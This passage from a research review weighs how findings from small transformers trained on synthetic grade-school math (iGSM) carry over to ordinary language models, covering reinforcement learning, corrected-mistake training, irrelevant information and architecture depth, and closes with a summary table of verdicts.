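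Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a". These combined steps overtook the single ones only late in training, after about 12,500 rounds.

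The combined steps were mostly valid, even though the reward depended only on the answer and the output format. The researchers also trained the model to imitate its own successful solutions. Results improved faster at first than with GRPO but then stalled, and the model took many more invalid shortcuts. The researchers' explanation is that imitation copies everything in a successful solution, including useless or wrong steps, while GRPO suppresses steps that are more common in failures.

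This result suggests a drawback of process rewards. Zhang and colleagues' process reward counts every quantity missing from a solution as an error, so it would penalize a model for correctly combining two steps into one. Process rewards keep solutions easy to check, but they may prevent a model from discovering the shorter procedures that let it solve longer problems.

Qu separates two things a model can have before reinforcement learning: the individual skills that a solution needs, and some chance of writing a complete solution. In experiments with three small language models, some models could carry out every step reliably but didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because they never wrote a complete solution for the algorithm to reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions, reinforcement learning produced large gains. This supports Zhang and colleagues'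 account of mid-training and would explain why practice at an op of 17 to 20 failed even though the model had learned every kind of step in pretraining.

Theoretical work also supports this. According to *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026), in the worst case any algorithm that learns from outcome rewards may need exponentially many scored attempts to improve much on its base model. This worst-case result is only weak evidence about typical problems.

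## How far the findings carry over to real language models

Researchers have repeated a few of these experiments on models trained on internet text, most directly for reinforcement learning. For the other findings, the nearest test on such a model resembles the original experiment less closely, and Davis doubts the comparison makes sense at all.

### What each side would have to show

Davis doesn't accept that the iGSM models are language models. He defines a large language model as a transformer trained on a very large and highly diverse body of text. The iGSM models were trained only on arithmetic constraints, written in about half a dozen sentence forms. He puts their vocabulary at a few hundred words. It is probably over a thousand, since the generator draws on sixteen lists of about 100 names each, but this hardly affects his argument. He thinks the training text shapes a model's behavior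 at least as much as the architecture does. In his view, a GPT-2 trained on iGSM is hardly closer to the real GPT-2 than a k-gram model is. A k-gram model is a 1990s kind of program that predicts each word from the few words before it.

He does concede that if the small model can do something, a large language model might be able to do it too. That covers claims about ability, since one 12-layer transformer that reliably skips unneeded quantities is enough to show that the architecture permits it. But several of the best-known iGSM findings are about what ordinary models do, why they go wrong or how best to train them, and the concession doesn't cover those.

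Ye and colleagues don't claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4. They defend the setting because it lets them know exactly what a model has trained on. In 2024, GPT-4 couldn't solve medium iGSM problems with 11 operations even when given worked examples, so they also expect later models to train on synthetic mathematics, perhaps on iGSM problems that an existing model has rewritten in natural prose. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* compares the approach to physics experiments on frictionless planes. The comparison is limited because physicists have a formula for adding friction back, but nobody has one for how ordinary text would change a result on iGSM.

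To win more than an argument about wording, Davis would need to show that some findings vanish or reverse in models trained on ordinary text. His review reports no experiments, so it doesn't show this. Ye and colleagues would need to show that their findings correctly predict how such models behave, in tests that could have proved the predictions wrong.

Their own research series contains good evidence for Davis's premise about training text. For Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. He gave them the birth years of three people, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when the second group was born. The models could only guess, even when the whole text was about 100 tokens long.

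The iGSM model has about a tenth as many weights as the larger models and trains on roughly 39 billion tokens. Yet the version trained on answers alone solves 98% of five-operation problems without writing any steps. The larger models included ordinary transformers, so the difference probably comes mainly from the training text. Davis could cite this to support his view that the training set matters as much as the architecture. It also supports using synthetic data, because someone who studied only the larger models might conclude that small transformers can't combine two facts.

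### Long problems and the mistakes in them

Ye and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from spring 2024, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, on medium problems with 2 to 20 operations. To make the problems easier, they used arithmetic modulo 5 instead of 23, limited each category to four items, and added a paragraph at the start listing which items contained which others. They also gave the models five worked examples and checked only the final answer.

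A program that always answered 0 would have been right about 32% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo did little better on problems with 9 or more operations, as did GPT-4o on problems with 11 or more. The small iGSM models do far better under a much stricter check, but they were trained on millions of such problems, while the GPT-4 models were given five examples.

The figures are rough because there are only 30 problems at each length. A model with a true accuracy of 32% could easily score anywhere from about 15% to 50% on 30 problems, so a model with some remaining skill could look like it was guessing. The two models are also more than two years old, and the GPT-4 figures are evidence only about 2024. GSM-Infinite, which Zhou and colleagues designed for large models, is a better test for newer ones.

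The test can't show whether ordinary models solve problems longer than any they were trained on, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how long their training problems were. It can still show what mistakes they make, and the GPT-4 models made the same two kinds as the iGSM models. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings apply in practice.

This is weaker support than it seems. The researchers had removed hard arithmetic, unfamiliar names and most of the English from the problems, so a solver could make few mistakes other than losing track of the dependencies. They also give examples of the mistakes without counting them, so the two kinds of model might make them at very different rates.

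On ordinary mathematics, most errors are of other kinds. In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify the mistakes that four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights made on MATH, a set of problems harder than GSM8K. The most common were misreading the question, using a formula where it doesn't apply, and miscalculating. iGSM has no formulas, its arithmetic is trivial and its sentences follow fixed patterns, which rules out most of these errors. Some misreadings may overlap with iGSM mistakes, since they include ignoring a condition in the question. But a theory of why iGSM models fail can explain only some of the failures of ordinary models.

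### Irrelevant information

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used templates to generate many versions of the same grade-school question. Every model tested did worse when only the numbers changed, and accuracy also fell as questions gained more clauses. Adding a single clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%, and even the best models of the time did much worse.

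The iGSM models behave very differently. In the 2026 rerun, the normally trained model answered every 10-operation problem correctly, even though a typical problem contained about 11 irrelevant sentences. One reason is that iGSM's training problems regularly include such sentences. Another is that the two tests define "irrelevant" differently. In iGSM, a sentence is irrelevant if the dependency graph doesn't connect it to the question. In *GSM-Symbolic*, whether a distracting clause is irrelevant depends on its meaning, so a model needs common sense to recognize it.

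Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current language models can't perform genuine logical reasoning and instead replicate steps from their training data. The iGSM results show that a small transformer can learn to ignore irrelevant facts in problems whose templates it has never seen. This is evidence against the hypothesis as a claim about transformers in general, but not as a description of the models of 2024.

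Later evidence suggests that the weakness shrinks in stronger models, at least for small changes. In the 2025 comparison of original and lightly altered GSM8K questions described earlier, GPT-4o did about as well on both versions, while the much smaller Gemma 2 2B did clearly worse on the altered one. *AbstRaL* (2025) also describes the problem as worst in smaller models, and includes distracting clauses among the changes that cause it, along with new names and numbers. None of these results includes a leading model from 2026.

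### Training on corrected mistakes

Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* recommends putting mistakes and corrections into the pretraining data and advises against teaching correction by fine-tuning. *LEMMA* tests such fine-tuning on models trained on ordinary text and finds that it works better than this advice would suggest.

Pan and colleagues used the training questions of GSM8K and MATH to build about 89,000 solutions that each contain a mistake, a sentence or two explaining it, and a correct continuation. Some mistakes came from Llama 3 8B itself. GPT-4o invented the others, following the types of error the researchers had found in their survey. Each wrong solution stops at its first wrong step. GPT-4o then either corrects that step and continues, or abandons the approach and starts the problem over.

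The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after this training with its accuracy after fine-tuning on a similar number of correct solutions written by GPT-4o.

| Fine-tuning data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 72.1 | 31.8 |
| Mistakes with corrections | 79.2 | 38.3 |
| The same, using only the model's own mistakes | 74.3 | 32.1 |
| The same, without stopping at the first wrong step | 69.4 | 22.8 |

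The corrected mistakes raised accuracy by about seven points on both tests. For DeepSeekMath, a model already specialised in mathematics, the average over seven tests rose from 65.2% to 70.1%. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100,000 examples was enough to help these models, whereas the iGSM model needed full fine-tuning on as many tokens as its original pretraining. One plausible reason is that these models had already seen people correct themselves in ordinary text, while an iGSM model pretrained on error-free solutions has never seen a correction.

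The last row of the table fits the synthetic result well. In iGSM retry data, a wrong start ends before it produces any value. When Pan and colleagues let a mistake continue before correcting it, the model did worse than with correct solutions alone. Immediate correction seems to matter in both settings.

In the third row, training on the model's own mistakes brought almost no improvement on MATH, and nearly all of the gain came from mistakes that GPT-4o invented. Pan and colleagues attribute this to variety, since a model's own errors tend to be alike. The result agrees with the finding that fake mistakes can help an iGSM model, but not with the common idea that a model learns best from errors it would really make.

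The size of the gain is uncertain. Ye and colleagues matched the number of tokens, but these researchers matched only the number of examples, and a solution with a mistake, an explanation and a correction is longer than a correct one. The corrections also sometimes contain a second approach to the problem, which might help by itself. On DeepSeekMath, two earlier methods of teaching reflection, with about the same number of examples, averaged 60.1% and 63.8%, below the 65.2% for correct solutions alone. Wu and colleagues found small or no gains from injected errors in smaller pretrained models. So fine-tuning on corrected mistakes can work on real models, but the result depends heavily on which mistakes are used and where they stop.

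None of this tests the main recommendation. Testing it would require comparing two models pretrained on ordinary text, one of them with mistakes and corrections mixed into its math data.

### Reinforcement learning

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* offers the cleanest comparison, because it changes the pretraining while keeping the task and the training procedure nearly the same. The problems are again sets of quantities that depend on one another, and the reward again depends only on the answer and its format. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary 3-billion-weight model that had never trained on the task, instead of a model pretrained on easier problems of this kind.

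| Practice problems for the Qwen model | Accuracy on problems of complexity 15 |
|---|---|
| Complexity 15 only | 52.9% |
| All complexities from 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| All complexities from 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

As with the synthetic model, practicing only on the hardest problems was the worst choice. The model in the last row never practiced on anything above complexity 10, but it beat the model that practiced on the test length by almost 39 points. The gap between hard-only and mixed practice was 43 points here and 42 in the synthetic version, but the paper defines complexity separately for each experiment, so the similarity may be luck. The hard-only models' loss curves had levelled off, so longer training probably wouldn't have closed the gap. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

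The strongest argument for synthetic experiments is that a theory developed on chains of letters and tested on a small synthetic model correctly predicted what an ordinary model would do. The researchers note that the test on the ordinary model covers one mathematical task and one fine-tuning setup. They present it as evidence that the mechanism matters in practice, not as a survey of reinforcement learning.

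The claim that reinforcement learning can add new abilities is harder to carry over to real language models. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, cite several papers that argue reinforcement learning mostly amplifies what a model could already do. They tested this with Llama 3.2 3B on six sets of mathematics problems, most of them from competitions, using pass@64 as the measure.

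Before reinforcement learning, the researchers added a mid-training stage. The model wrote many solutions to GSM8K training questions, each following a problem-solving strategy from the mathematician George Pólya, such as working backward or breaking a problem into parts. For each question, they kept up to 64 solutions that reached the right answer and followed the strategy, then fine-tuned the model on them.

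| Training | Average pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 46.30 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 44.21 |
| Mid-training with 16 strategies | 47.67 |
| Mid-training with 16 strategies, then reinforcement learning | 48.09 |
| Mid-training with 64 strategies | 48.17 |
| Mid-training with 64 strategies, then reinforcement learning | 47.62 |

In the real model, reinforcement learning alone lowered average pass@64 by about two points. This was somewhat worse than either result in Zhang and colleagues' synthetic experiments, where reinforcement learning left pass@128 unchanged on problems within the pretraining range and raised it on slightly harder ones. The real model's pass@64 rose from 12.8% to 16.9% on the 2025 AIME competition but fell on easier tests, for example from 87.8% to 83.4% on 500 problems from MATH.

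Mid-training prevented the loss, as Zhang and colleagues' results would suggest. But most of the gain in the table came before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@64 by 0.4 points in one case and lowered it by 0.6 in the other, changes too small to call a gain or a loss. The two studies also used mid-training differently. Zhang and colleagues trained on problems harder than those in pretraining, while RRV and colleagues used grade-school questions, far easier than the competition problems in the tests, and varied how the model solved them.

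They offer a mathematical reason why variety should help. Suppose a model puts a probability of 1 − ε on one next token and ε on everything else. One training update of strength ηA, where η is the learning rate and A measures how much better than average the attempt was, changes the probability of that token by about

ηA × ε²

If the model instead divides its probability equally among N tokens, the change for the chosen one is about

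ηA × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)

A model that gives its next token a probability of 99% therefore moves by 0.0001 ηA, while a model split evenly between two tokens moves by 0.25 ηA, or 2,500 times as much. Reinforcement learning has almost nothing to adjust in a model that has learned only one way to start a solution. This happens at the level of the individual token, but the effect resembles the one in GRPO when every attempt at a problem succeeds and the scores cancel out.

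In a further experiment, fine-tuning on 463 questions with 16 solutions each gave a relative improvement of about 7% over fine-tuning on 7,408 questions with one solution each. In another, when the solutions followed the strategies but reached wrong answers, the models did worse on all six tests than models trained with reinforcement learning alone. Uncorrected wrong solutions therefore seem to harm ordinary models, which is at least consistent with the importance of immediate correction in retry data.

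RRV and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning led models to combine strategies within one solution more often. After mid-training with 16 strategies, 23.3% of sampled solutions to the 2024 AIME problems used more than one strategy, and after reinforcement learning 56.7% did. The sample is small, with one solution for each of the competition's 30 problems, and GPT-4o-mini judged which strategies appeared. Still, the result resembles that of Abdulsalam and colleagues, whose model learned to merge two rules into one on a rewriting task. RRV and colleagues leave open whether such combinations are really new, because outsiders can see little of a released model's training data. Synthetic pretraining removes this obstacle because researchers control all the training data.

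### Depth and architecture

The claim that depth matters more than width has the least direct support from ordinary models. A direct test would train deep and wide models of equal size on ordinary text and compare their reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues came closest with their looped models. Their results on ordinary text suggest that the number of sequential steps matters more for reasoning than for predicting text in general, but don't show how much a few extra layers would help.

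The effect may also be smaller in practice, because ordinary models can write out the backward search from the question, which by Ye and colleagues' account removes the need for depth. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* gave its Qwen model a version of the task in which the relevant variables form a single chain. Another language model read 100 of the Qwen model's correct solutions and judged that 98 first traced the chain backward in writing and then computed the values forward. This model thus wrote down the planning that iGSM models have to do within their layers, though its problems were simpler than iGSM's branching graphs and the count leaves out wrong solutions.

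Part 4.1 also tests Canon layers in ordinary pretraining. A Canon layer is a small step that mixes each hidden state with the ones just before it. The test uses the same 1.3-billion-parameter models that failed on birth years. Changing only the random seed moved test scores by 2 to 4 points, while the designs usually differed by 1 to 2 points, so many of the comparisons were inconclusive.

Three results were clear despite the noise, and all of them match the synthetic ones. Canon layers brought transformers with no position encoding up to the level of those with rotary encoding, and they brought gated linear attention up to the level of Mamba2. Removing Mamba2's built-in mixing step lowered it to the level of gated linear attention. However, these results concern designs that start out weak. The best-known synthetic claim is that Canon layers double the reasoning depth of an ordinary transformer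 with rotary encoding, but the summary of the real-text results lists no comparable gain for that design. Since every model failed at two reasoning steps, the test couldn't have detected a change from, say, four steps to eight.

Allen-Zhu says preliminary results from models with 1 to 8 billion weights, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, closely match the synthetic findings. He also argues that synthetic tasks may predict which designs will do best once training data improves. That could be right, but noisy results consistent with a prediction aren't enough to confirm it. Testing this one would require models large enough to reason over several steps.

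The table sets each finding beside its nearest test on models trained on ordinary text.

| Finding | Synthetic result | Nearest test on ordinary models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models solve problems longer than those in training | 78% correct at 23 operations in 2024, 40% in the rerun | GPT-4o near guessing from 11 operations (2024), but its training lengths are unknown | Untested |
| Models ignore irrelevant information | Almost no unneeded steps on standard problems | Accuracy fell by up to 65% after one added clause, in Mirzadeh and colleagues | Contradicted for 2024 models |
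| Models combine facts without writing steps | 98% correct at five operations | Models with 1.3 billion weights fail at two steps, in *Physics of Language Models* | Contradicted at that scale |
| Errors come from losing track of dependencies | Many first errors involve quantities that aren't ready | GPT-4 made similar mistakes on iGSM, but misreadings, wrong formulas and miscalculations dominate on MATH | Mixed |
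| Right answers can follow invalid steps | 32% of correct answers at 23 operations | One in six correct physics solutions, in Yeadon and colleagues | Confirmed, at a different rate |
| Corrected mistakes help in pretraining | 78% to 94% at 23 operations | None close | Untested |
| Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach correction | Little or no gain from LoRA | Gains of about seven points in Pan and colleagues, little in Wu and colleagues | Mixed |
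| Practice on only the hardest problems fails | 43% against 85% with easier problems mixed in | 53% against 96% for Qwen2.5-3B | Confirmed on one task |
| Mid-training improves reinforcement learning | 10.8 points on longer problems | About 4 points in RRV and colleagues, nearly all present before reinforcement learning | Mixed |
| Depth matters more than width | 8 layers beat 4 by about 20 points at similar size | Looped models, indirectly | Untested |
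| Canon layers extend reasoning depth | Two to four times as many steps | Clear gains for weaker designs, unclear for ordinary transformers | Mixed |
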